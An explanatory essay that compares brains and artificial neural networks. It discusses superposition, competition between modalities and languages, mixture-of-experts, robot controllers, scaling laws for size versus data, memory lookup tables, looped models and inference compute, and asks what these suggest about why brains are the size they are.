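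At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain does about 10^24 operations in 30 years. The largest training run of 2020 used about 10^23. If computing power grew 3.6 times a year, the rate Alexander reports, the largest run in 2026 would use about 2 × 10^26, or 200 times as many as the brain. Language models are also trained on far more text than people read. Someone who read 250 words a minute without stopping for 80 years would read about 10 billion words, while Kimi K2 was trained on over a thousand times as much text.

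People may need so much less text than language models partly because they have senses. A child can look again at something puzzling, or pick it up and turn it over, while a language model has to learn from what people have written. If so, the tissue that a text-only system leaves out also helps a brain learn, and the system makes up for it with more training. Evolution may be another reason, because it shaped the brain's wiring before a child starts learning, and a count of one lifetime's operations doesn't include that.

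## Do artificial networks give up one ability to gain another?

A text-only program can do without much of what a brain uses for seeing and moving. But many current AI systems use one network for text, images and sound, and some also control robots. If these abilities compete for the network's parameters, a network trained without one of them should be better at the others, as the allocation view predicts. Researchers can test this more directly in machines than in animals, because they can train two networks that differ only in what they learn.

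### Shared parameters and conflicting updates

To train a network, a computer measures the network's error on some examples and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce that error. Most parameters affect many tasks, so a change that helps with one task can hurt another. Suppose two tasks share a single parameter *w*, and the error is (*w* − 1)² on task A and (*w* − 3)² on task B. Training on both together settles at *w* = 2, which leaves an error of 1 on each. Further training on B alone moves *w* to 3, and the error on A rises to 4.

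A second parameter would let the network do both tasks perfectly, so the compromise at *w* = 2 comes from a shortage of capacity. But even a network with room for both tasks can forget A if it is then trained only on B, because none of the new examples test A. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and preventing it usually requires changing how the network is trained.

### Storing more features than units

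Abilities can also interfere with each other because of how a network stores information. Networks represent properties of their input, called features, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". A layer can represent more features than it has units (artificial neurons), which researchers call superposition.

In the simplest case, one unit stores two features. A positive value means the first is present, and a negative value means the second is. This works unless both are present, when they cancel out. If each appears independently in 1% of inputs, they appear together in only 1 in 10,000. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the rarer the two features are, the closer a network can come to recovering both perfectly. This requires a step that discards negative values. Without one, the network misses at least half of the variation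 in each feature.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed small networks learning to do this. One stored five features in two units by arranging them like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72° apart, so a reading of one feature also picks up 31% of each neighbour that is present. In general,

reading of feature *i* = *a*ᵢ + the sum over every other feature *j* of *a*ⱼ × (overlap of *i* and *j*)

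where *a* is the strength of a feature in the current input. The sum is the interference, and it is zero when no overlapping feature is present. The paper's hypothesis is that real networks are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks".

A wider layer, one with more units, has less interference. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses a standard result about how far apart many directions can be. If a layer with *m* units stores *n* features, the largest squared overlap between two features is at least (*n* − *m*)/(*m*(*n* − 1)). The table applies this formula to an invented network.

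| Features stored | Units | Lowest possible value of the largest squared overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.00099 |
| 50,000 | 1,000 | 0.00098 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 0.00049 |

Doubling the number of units halves the interference, but forgetting half the features reduces it by only about 1%. This favours the size view, because giving up an ability would barely improve the storage of the others. But the formula covers only storage. Shi and colleagues report that for some families of logical tasks, computing new features takes more width than storing the results. Dropping an ability could therefore still free parameters used for computation.

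### Why would more neurons help with a puzzle?

Superposition suggests an answer to a question from Astral Codex Ten's *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?*, where Scott Alexander asks why 150 billion neurons should do better on IQ puzzles than 100 billion. More neurons would help someone remember more facts, but a typical IQ puzzle shows a few shapes and needs hardly any facts. Alexander doubts that the extra neurons just store more old puzzles, because practising thousands of them helps only a little. Saying that a bigger brain has a bigger pattern-matching region leaves unexplained why a bigger region works better.

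His best guess is that a brain with too few neurons has to use each one to represent too many concepts. Solving a puzzle means testing many possible rules before the pattern of activity that represents the problem fades into noise. If concepts overlapped less, the search could be more accurate and the pattern might last longer.

*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studied a toy network that stores and recovers features. If the network is too narrow, it leaves some features out. Once it is wide enough to represent them all, its error falls in inverse proportion to its width and rises roughly as the square of the number of features active at once. A puzzle that needs few facts may still be demanding in this way, because the solver has to track shapes, positions and half-tested rules at once.

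Suppose a brain with 100 billion neurons is solving a 20-step puzzle, and interference gives each step a 3% chance of going wrong. If interference falls in inverse proportion to the number of neurons, a brain with 150 billion has a 2% chance of error at each step. Its chance of getting all 20 steps right is 67%, compared with 54% for the smaller brain. Small differences in precision can therefore matter a lot in a long chain of reasoning, even if both brains know the same facts.

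A friend of Alexander's gave him a different answer, about how networks learn. A network with more adjustable parts can represent more functions, so training has more nearly right solutions to find. A network that is barely large enough has to reuse one pattern for several problems, and getting better at one problem can make it worse at another. Both answers could be right, since the friend's concerns how a network finds a method and the earlier one concerns how reliably the network applies it.

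Liu and colleagues found strong superposition in four families of real language models, and the models' errors fell with width about as the theory predicts. Other theories also predict that error falls steadily with size, so the match doesn't prove that interference is the cause. The explanation is more speculative for brains, because nobody seems to have measured whether individuals with more neurons have less interference. Superposition can explain how extra neurons might help with a puzzle, but not how much they help. In the mouse experiment, animals with more neurons didn't do better, and brain volume explains only about 6% of the variation in human IQ.

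### Speech, images and text in one network

The first broad measurements of competition between kinds of data, or modalities, came from Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*. They ran over 250 experiments on seven modalities, including text, speech, images and computer code. They converted everything into tokens, so that one network could learn to predict a piece of sound in the same way as a piece of a word. For a network trained equally on two modalities, they proposed this law:

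error = average error of two separate networks − *C* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the total number of training tokens. *C* is the greatest benefit the two modalities can give each other, and the last two terms measure the harm from competition between them. The researchers estimated *C*, *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* separately for each pair. Since the harm shrinks as the network and its training data grow, the benefit should eventually outweigh it.

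For speech and text, they predicted that reaching this point with the least computation would take 28.35 billion parameters and 45.12 billion tokens. They then trained a network with 30 billion parameters on slightly more data, and it did better than separate speech and text networks with 30 billion parameters each. During training, smaller networks often stopped improving at one modality for long periods. One with 2.7 billion parameters made no progress on speech for about 15,000 steps. These pauses were rarer in larger networks, as we would expect if they came from competition for parameters.

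Later studies of text and images reach different conclusions about how much competition remains. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) trained networks from scratch and concluded that the problem can largely be solved. Adding video to the training data slightly improved predictions of familiar kinds of text and slightly worsened predictions of an unfamiliar kind. Adding captioned images did more harm, apparently because captions are unlike ordinary writing. In a test of answering questions about images, a network trained on 20 billion tokens of such questions and 80 billion of video, captioned images or plain text did better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone. If there were a simple trade-off, replacing four-fifths of the questions with other data would have made the network worse at answering them.

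Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, found more competition in 268 experiments with text, images and audio. In their law, a modality that makes up a fraction *h* of the training data can use *N* × *e*^(*c*(1 − *h*)) of the model's *N* parameters. The fitted value of *c* was −0.46 for text, −0.85 for images and −1.87 for audio.

| Modality | Effective parameters at half of the data | Effective parameters at a tenth of the data |
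|---|---|---|
| Text | 79% | 66% |
| Images | 65% | 47% |
| Audio | 39% | 19% |

These percentages add up to more than 100 because modalities can share parameters. By this law, a network trained on equal amounts of text and images would need about 1.5 times as many parameters to give each as much capacity as it would have alone. Two separate networks would need twice as many. Text and images therefore compete for capacity, but sharing reduces the number of extra parameters needed to make up for the loss.

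The law also includes terms for how much one kind of data helps or hinders learning from another. In an equal mix, images make each text token worth about three-quarters of a token. Removing these terms hardly changed the law's average accuracy, so they are less certain than the competition for capacity, whose removal increased the law's error by 38%. The complete law predicted eight of nine results from new training runs to within 2.6%, including those for a network larger than any used to fit it.

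The two papers agree that learning text helps a network interpret images. But Khandelwal and colleagues found that learning text made networks worse at producing images, while *Beyond Language Modeling* found that it helped. Khandelwal's networks predicted an image one token at a time, whereas those in *Beyond Language Modeling* made an image by gradually removing noise. How much abilities compete may therefore depend on both the abilities themselves and how engineers represent the data.

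The order of training matters too. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) compared training on text and images from the start with adding images after 60% of training. Starting with both gave better results, even on language.

Some abilities need two modalities at once, so a network that gave up either modality would lose them. In *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026), a network received an image of one digit and a recording of another, and had to output the last digit of their sum. No amount of separate images and recordings taught it to do this. With matched pairs, it made no progress until it had about 2,900, and it needed more if it trained on each pair only a few times. When it trained on all the pairs first and the unmatched examples afterwards, it learned the task and then forgot it.

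### Many languages

Languages compete in a similar way, which researchers call the curse of multilinguality. *ATLAS* (2025) found that the error due to limited network size scales as the number of languages to the power 0.11, while the error due to limited data scales as that number to the power −0.04. Doubling the number of languages raises the first kind of error by about 8%. It lowers the second by about 3%, because languages help each other. To add languages without losing quality, developers need a larger network and more data in total, though enlarging the network has the greater effect.

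Doubling the number of languages increases one part of the error by only 8%. If each language needed its own parameters, doubling the number would leave each with half as many. The small increase suggests that a network uses much of what it learns for several languages at once.

### Do separate experts reduce competition?

Engineers can reduce competition by giving different inputs different parameters. In an ordinary, or dense, network, every token uses all the parameters. In a mixture-of-experts network, some layers contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. This is how Kimi K2 uses about 3% of its parameters for each token.

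*Beyond Language Modeling* measured perplexity, a score that falls as a network predicts text better. Giving text and images separate blocks lowered perplexity from 15.93 to 15.13 without any more computation per token. In a slightly improved version of that network, learned routing among experts lowered it from 15.06 to 12.49. Some of that gain probably came from size, because the network with experts also had many more parameters. Performance on both text and images continued to improve as the number of experts rose from 32 to 1,008, with 16 active throughout.

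Whether the experts specialise by modality varies from one network to another. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) found experts that clearly specialised in text or in images, especially in the early layers, and several that served both. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, most experts came to handle text, while image and mixed experts were more common in later layers. The network also used nearly the same experts to interpret images as to produce them.

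Khandelwal and colleagues found almost no division of experts between text and images. On a scale from 0 (identical use of experts) to 1 (completely different), the difference was 0.003 in their largest set of experiments. They suggest the cause may be a training rule that spreads work evenly across experts. That can't be the whole explanation, because the network in *Beyond Language Modeling* used a similar rule and its experts still specialised. That network had 256 small experts and used 16 at a time, while Khandelwal and colleagues' had 16 larger ones and used two at a time. Having more, smaller experts may have made the work easier to divide.

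So a network can handle several modalities without reserving parameters for each. Where the experts do specialise, the division emerges during training, and text and images end up with unequal shares. This resembles a change of allocation in a brain. But engineers can add experts without much increasing the computation for each token, while a brain has to keep its extra neurons alive even when they aren't firing.

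### What happens when a language model learns to control a robot?

The largest losses come from training a model to control a robot. Engineers usually start with a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, and train it further on demonstrations that pair camera images with a robot's movements. In *Bring Back Language to Actions*, Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026) tested two robot controllers, π0-FAST and π0.5, that other researchers had built from the vision-language model PaliGemma. The last row of the table shows a combination of PaliGemma and π0.5 that the team made without retraining either.

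| | Questions about everyday images | Questions about the state of objects, in a robot setting | Simulated robot tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 53.8% | 44.4% | 0% |
| π0-FAST | 9.9% | 15.5% | 70–88% |
| π0.5 | 8.2% | 8.8% | 88–96% |
| π0.5 combined with PaliGemma | 48.7% | 32.3% | 88–93% |

The combined model recovered most of the controller's lost ability to answer questions about everyday images, with almost no loss of robot control. It was no larger than the controller, so the controller had lost this ability because training overwrote it, not for lack of space.

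To make the combination, Aissi and colleagues subtracted PaliGemma's parameters from the controller's. They used a standard mathematical technique to split the difference in each layer into components, then learned what fraction of each component to keep, so they adjusted about 380,000 fractions instead of 3 billion parameters. Simply averaging PaliGemma with π0-FAST produced a model that completed no robot tasks. The combination based on π0.5 completed over 90% of the tasks only when it could use at least 1,024 components per layer, so robot control was spread widely through the network.

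The recovery was incomplete for questions in a robot setting, so some competition may remain. The team used small models and only simulated robots. The tests measured simple visual understanding more than long chains of reasoning. Still, the result shows why a drop in one ability after training in another is weak evidence of limited capacity.

*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) attributes part of the damage to the demonstrations, which each contain many images and movements but only one written instruction. The network can therefore learn to predict movements from the images and ignore the words. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) attributes similar losses in language models to interference. If features overlap, changing the parameters that serve one also disturbs others.

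Engineers can try to prevent forgetting by mixing questions about images and language into the robot training. *Seeing to Act* reports that this helps, but π0.5 was trained this way and still answered only 8.2% of the image questions correctly. Engineers can also freeze the original model and train a small additional part to produce movements, but the model then can't adapt fully to the robot.

*Actions as Language* (2025) instead described the robot's movements in ordinary words. This made the new examples more like the text the model had already learned from, so a small adjustment to its parameters was enough. In over 800 experiments with real robots, the model could still follow instructions in several languages and carry out new tasks that required general knowledge.

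A general-purpose model can also control a robot without being retrained, which avoids forgetting. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave several language models control of bodies including a robotic arm, a real four-legged robot and a simulated humanoid. The models controlled these bodies through methods ranging from direct motor commands to higher-level instructions.

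### Does weak perception mean that reasoning took its place?

Moravec's paradox predicts that seeing and moving will be harder for machines than reasoning. A model that reasons well but sees badly may have had less visual data to learn from, so its poor vision isn't evidence that it gave up perception to gain reasoning. A trade-off between the two would be the better explanation if a network of the same size, with the same training in vision but less in text, saw better.

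In *Beyond Language Modeling*, learning from text improved networks' abilities with images rather than weakening them. With the same training on questions about images, a network answered them better if it had also learned from plain text. The researchers also trained networks on different combinations of text and image data, with up to 100 billion tokens of each. For any given amount of image data, adding text made the networks better at producing images.

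## Do artificial systems gain more from size or from spending resources differently?

Competition between text, images and sound shrinks as a network grows, which is one reason to build larger networks. But engineers can instead use computing power to train a smaller network on more data, or to let it work for longer on each answer. They can also change what a network's parameters do without changing how many it has.

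### Size against data

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token the network learns from. A network with *N* parameters that learns from *D* tokens therefore needs about 6 × *N* × *D* operations. With a fixed budget, doubling the parameters means halving the data. Researchers choose between the two with a scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of many training runs:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

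*L* is the loss, which measures how badly the network predicts the next token. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is that from having too little data.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, fitted the formula to 240 training runs and got *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *α* = 0.3478, *B* = 2085.43 and *β* = 0.3658. The table uses these numbers to compare three networks that each take about 5 × 10^23 operations to train.

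| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss from too few parameters | Loss from too little data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| 70 billion | 1.2 trillion | 0.081 | 0.080 | 1.978 |
| 7 billion | 12 trillion | 0.182 | 0.034 | 2.033 |

The network with 70 billion parameters beats one four times its size. The networks in the first two rows are close to two real DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, and the smaller Chinchilla did better on most tests. The last row shows that an engineer can also make a network too small, since 7 billion parameters are too few to make full use of 12 trillion tokens.

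Researchers at first favoured size. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised using ten times as much compute to train a network 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each for the same increase in compute. Their advice became a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues later found that Hoffmann's team had stopped one of its calculations too early. The published formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected one implies about 20, which matches how the team trained its model Chinchilla.

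Developers soon used far more than 20 tokens per parameter. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 learned from 2 trillion tokens, or 286 per parameter, and the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 learned from 8 trillion, or 889 per parameter. The rule minimises the compute used for training, but a popular model also takes a lot of compute to run. Running a network takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes, so running uses more compute in total once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it learned from. The smallest network in the table predicts text slightly worse than the others, but it takes a tenth as much compute to run as the middle one.

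The formula itself is also changing. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that increasing size and data together lowers the loss by more than the two separate improvements added up. The usual formula can't represent this, so they raised the sum of its last two terms to a power *k*:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = (*A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*)^*k* + *E*

This cut the average error in predicting much larger runs from 5.2% to 0.7% on their own training runs, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on another team's. The two formulas can disagree a hundredfold about the best number of tokens per parameter at the largest budgets, so 20 isn't a settled constant.

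### Facts need space

The best way to divide computing between model size and training data also depends on the task. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets. The best model for factual questions was larger and had learned from less data than the best model for general text prediction. For writing code, which the researchers used as a proxy for reasoning, the best model was smaller and had learned from more data.

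Factual questions might have favoured larger networks than code did just because the training data contained more factual text than code. But the difference remained when the proportions were varied to give each the same share of the data. This check was feasible only at the smallest budget. Code is also an imperfect proxy for reasoning, since a programmer has to remember the names of many commands.

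A likely explanation is that skills can be compressed and many facts can't. A network that has learned to add doesn't need to store the answer to every sum, but no rule will give it the year a particular bridge opened. If the year could be any of about 500, storing it takes 9 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites estimates that language models can store between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, 7 billion parameters could hold 14 to 25 billion bits, or about 2 to 3 gigabytes. The lower estimate comes from training networks on invented biographies, so that researchers knew exactly how much there was to memorise. A real model will store fewer useful facts if it has seen each one only a few times.

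Li also tested real models with 1,400 questions about facts ranging from well known to very obscure. Across 93 models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. In mixture-of-experts networks, the total number of parameters predicted knowledge better than the number used for each token. So a parameter can be useful for the facts it stores even if the network seldom uses it.

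### Dividing parameters between calculation and memory

If facts and reasoning need different things, a network might do better with a separate part for each. An ordinary language model has to compute what even familiar names refer to. When one model processed "Diana, Princess of Wales", its second layer represented only the country of Wales, and it had identified the person by the sixth. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with a large table for directly looking up information about the last two or three tokens.

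In one experiment, researchers varied how many of a mixture-of-experts network's parameters went into a table, while keeping the total number of parameters and the computation per token fixed. The network predicted text best when the table held 20 to 25% of the parameters left inactive for any given token and experts held the rest. When the table was too large, the network had too few experts for calculation.

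They then trained four larger models on the same 262 billion tokens. All four used 3.8 billion parameters for each token.

| | Dense | Experts | Experts and table | Experts and larger table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 4.1 billion | 26.7 billion | 26.7 billion | 39.5 billion |
| Loss on new text | 1.768 | 1.634 | 1.622 | 1.610 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 33.0% | 48.8% | 50.7% | 51.8% |
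| Varied reasoning problems (BBH) | 42.8% | 50.9% | 55.9% | 57.5% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 15.2% | 28.3% | 30.7% | 30.6% |

Comparing the second and third models tests allocation directly, because they have the same number of parameters but use them differently. Moving some parameters from experts to the table raised the reasoning score by 5 points, more than it raised the trivia score. Cheng and colleagues think the table frees the early layers from piecing together familiar phrases. In support of this, the fifth layer of the network with a table was most similar to about the twelfth layer of the one without.

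This resembles the allocation view's prediction that relieving a brain of one job should improve its thinking. But the network didn't give up any ability, since it also got better at trivia. It gained a way to do part of its work with less computation, which is as much a change of organisation as of allocation.

Size still had a bigger effect. Increasing the model from 4.1 to 26.7 billion parameters lowered the loss by 0.134, eleven times as much as reallocating parameters to the table did. Increasing it further to 39.5 billion lowered the loss by only 0.012, the same as the reallocation, though Cheng and colleagues think the largest model needed more training.

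They also switched off the table in a trained network. The network's trivia score fell to 29% of its original level, while its reading comprehension scores stayed between 81 and 93%. Some of the drop may come from the disruption itself, since the network had never learned to work without the table. Still, the contrast suggests that the table held many of the facts, and that understanding a passage depended mostly on the rest of the network.

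### How far have small models caught up?

Small models now do much of what only large ones could do a few years ago. Li estimated how much scores have risen over time among models of the same size.

| Test | Change per month at a fixed size |
|---|---|
| Difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) | +2.0 points |
| Harder exam questions in many subjects (MMLU-Pro) | +0.8 points |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | +0.6 points |
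| Li's factual questions | +0.1 points |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | +0.03 points |

At this rate, models of a given size gain about 24 points a year on difficult science questions and hardly any on factual ones. On Li's own questions, the change was too small to distinguish from zero. The comparison is less reliable for the other tests because it uses scores that developers published for 10 to 30 models, and developers may have trained their models on similar questions.

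The "densing law" is a widely cited estimate that models' ability per parameter doubles every 3.5 months. Li illustrates it with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023. But a tenfold reduction in size over three years means that ability per parameter doubled only about every 11 months. At the densing law's rate, the same reduction would have taken one year.

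Li divides a network's parameters into those for facts, those for skills such as reasoning, and those for language. If better training lets a network reason with fewer parameters, he expects the spare ones to be available to store facts. Yet recent models store no more facts than older ones of the same size. Perhaps better training freed few parameters because reasoning never used many, or developers used the freed ones for more reasoning.

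A small model can make up for some of this by searching the web, but it first has to detect that it lacks the information, which models often fail to do. In Li's tests, models gave wrong answers to 37 to 47% of questions about when something was founded or opened.

Another way to get more from a small network is to run its layers several times before it produces a token. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained networks with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters that run the same layers up to four times. On most tests, these networks matched ordinary ones with 4 and 8 billion parameters. In controlled experiments, looping didn't increase how much factual knowledge a network could store, about 2 bits per parameter, but it made the network much better at combining facts. A later paper, *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*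 (2026), cites other work that likewise found larger gains in reasoning than in memorisation.

Looping saves memory but not computation. Four passes through 2.6 billion parameters take about as many operations as one pass through 10 billion, so the looped network does more work per token than the 8-billion-parameter network it matches. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) used 116 training runs to compare reusing layers with adding new ones. A network with 410 million parameters that ran its middle layers four times predicted text as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much computation to train as one with a billion. When computation is the limit, adding new layers improves text prediction more than reusing old ones.

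More efficient algorithms have contributed almost as much to AI progress as additional computing power. Based on the growth rates that Scott Alexander reports, computing power accounts for about 54% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale, and algorithms account for the rest.

### Working longer on an answer

Computation that a trained network spends on answering is called inference compute. A network can use it to write out its reasoning, to revise a draft, or to try the same problem several times. If each try has a probability *p* of being right, the chance that at least one of *k* independent tries is right is

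1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A network that solves a problem on 5% of tries has a 75% chance of solving it at least once in 27 tries. More tries won't help if it has no chance of solving the problem.

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added a term for the number of tries, *G*/*k*^*γ*, to the usual scaling law. They compared networks with the same budgets for training and answering. A network with 37 million parameters could learn from about 115 billion tokens and make 27 tries at each question, while one with 901 million could learn from about 5 billion tokens and make one try.

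| Task | Small network, many tries | Larger network, one or two tries |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in several steps | 57.9% (37 million) | 18.4% (901 million) |
| Last word of a passage | 49.9% (37 million) | 27.3% (455 million) |
| Simple facts | 14.6% (84 million) | 5.8% (901 million) |

The small networks outscored the larger networks on all eight tasks, including the factual ones, presumably because they were trained on much more text and allowed more guesses. But on some tasks both sizes scored below 2%, so those results don't show much. All the networks had fewer than a billion parameters, and the researchers haven't yet tested whether the same balance is best for large models.

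The scoring also counts a question as solved if any of the tries is right, even if the network can't identify which one. That is reasonable when a computer can check the answer, as it can with a proof or a program that has to pass a test. It is less useful for the opening date of a bridge, where someone would already need to know the answer to pick it out of 27 guesses. Extra inference compute can therefore replace size most easily when a small network is sometimes right and checking an answer takes little work.

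People can also think for longer instead of having a larger brain, and thinking longer takes very little extra energy. But for a machine, 27 tries take 27 times as much computation as one.

### Would a doubled brain need 60 years to grow up?

Some researchers think scaling laws might also apply to brains. In a commentary, *The Convergence of AI code and Cortical Functioning*, the mathematician David Mumford argued that the cortex and artificial networks grew in similar ways (Mumford, 2020). The cortex grew from about 13 million neurons in a mouse to 16 billion in a human with little redesign, and engineers had enlarged artificial networks from a handful of parameters to 175 billion while training them in much the same way. But the similarity is loose, because a larger cortex is also wired differently, with a greater proportion of local connections in primates.

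Gros (2025), in *From generative AI to the brain*, used scaling laws to suggest why human brains aren't larger. If the best amount of training data rises in proportion to the number of parameters, training compute rises with the square of a network's size. Gros reasons that if a normal human brain takes 15 years to train, one twice as large would take four times as long, or 60 years. The larger brain would end up more capable but do worse than a normal one for perhaps the first 40 to 50 years, so evolution might not favour it. He offers this as a hypothesis and accepts that energy use may have limited brain size instead.

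Gros's factor of four should probably be two. Doubling the brain quadruples the total amount of calculation, but twice as many neurons work at once, so the larger brain also does twice as much calculation each second. The work therefore takes twice as long, or 30 years. Considering experience gives the same answer, because the larger brain needs twice as much experience but gets the same amount each year. The factor of four would be right if the larger brain had to run on the same total energy as the smaller one, because each neuron could then do only about half as much.

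Chimpanzees provide a rough check. Humans have about 2.2 times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, so if humans need 15 years, chimpanzees should need about 3 by Gros's rule and 7 by the corrected one. They take around ten years or more to mature, which fits the corrected rule better, although their bodies also need time to grow.

The larger brain also probably wouldn't lag behind at all. In both the usual scaling law and the version by Videau and colleagues, adding parameters never raises the predicted loss for a given amount of data. Doubling the size of the 70-billion-parameter network in the first table, while still training it on 1.2 trillion tokens, lowers its predicted loss from 1.978 to 1.961. The doubled network would match the original after about 0.7 trillion tokens, or 58% of the data. If brains followed the same formula, the doubled brain would reach a normal 15-year-old's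 level before it was nine, though 30 years of training would make the best use of its size.

Gros bases the lag on the observation that performance often stays fairly flat for most of training and rises quickly near the end. The scaling law doesn't rule this out, because researchers fit it to finished training runs. A large network halfway through a long run might do worse than a small one that has finished. But under Gros's rule, someone with a brain 10% larger than average would take about three years longer to mature, and a difference that large should be easy to notice.

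In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) trained over 600 artificial networks to recognise objects in pictures and compared them with primates. As the networks used more compute, their pattern of mistakes became steadily more like that of primates. Their internal activity also became more like that of neurons in the primate visual system, but this similarity levelled off at less than half of the maximum score. A network's behaviour can therefore keep becoming more like a primate's after its internal activity has stopped doing so, which is a reason for caution about applying its scaling law to brains.

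Gokce and Schrimpf estimate that the best way to use ten times as much compute to make a network more brainlike is to train a network only twice as large on about five times as much data. Networks whose structure already suited images had an advantage when data were scarce, but this advantage shrank as the data increased. An animal has only one lifetime to learn, so it may depend more on inherited wiring than a network trained on millions of pictures does.

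### Limits that machines don't share

A long training time is a much bigger problem for an animal than for a machine. Every person has to learn to talk and count from the beginning, while engineers can train a network once and copy its parameters to thousands of computers. They can also have many copies learn from different text at the same time and combine the changes, which lets a language model learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

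Artificial networks don't face the limits that the birth canal and food supply place on brain size. Money, electricity and memory speed still limit how large they can be, but engineers can sometimes get around these limits. Cheng and colleagues stored a lookup table with 100 billion parameters in a computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper than the memory on its AI chips, and the network ran less than 3% slower.

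The best balance between size and data may differ between brains and machines. For an animal, more experience means a longer childhood and so a greater risk of dying before it reproduces. An animal may therefore do better with many synapses and a short childhood, even if an engineer with the same amount of computation would choose a smaller network and more data.

It isn't even clear how to compare the two ratios. If we count words, a person who read non-stop for 80 years would have read only one word for every 15,000 synapses in the cortex, far below the 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann's team recommended. But a 30-year-old has received about 40 signals per synapse, excluding time asleep, if we instead use Moravec's estimate of what one retina sends to the brain. Most of those signals repeat those sent a moment earlier, and nobody knows how many are as useful to a brain as a token is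 to a language model.
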